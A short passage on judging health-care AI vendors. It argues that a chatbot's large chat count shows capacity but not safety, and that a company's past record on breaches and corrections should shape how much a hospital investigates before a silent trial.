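Heavy use in health care can mislead in the same way. Doctronic told Utah that its system had handled more than 14 million chats. That is good evidence that the system can serve many people at once, but not that its advice was safe, unless someone followed up with the users. Most of the chats were also not about renewing a prescription.

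A poor logistics record is therefore more informative than a good one. If a company hid breaches or ignored its drivers' corrections, a hospital has reason to reject the company before testing its medical software. A good record lets the hospital spend less time investigating the company's security and incident handling, but the hospital should still require the full silent trial.
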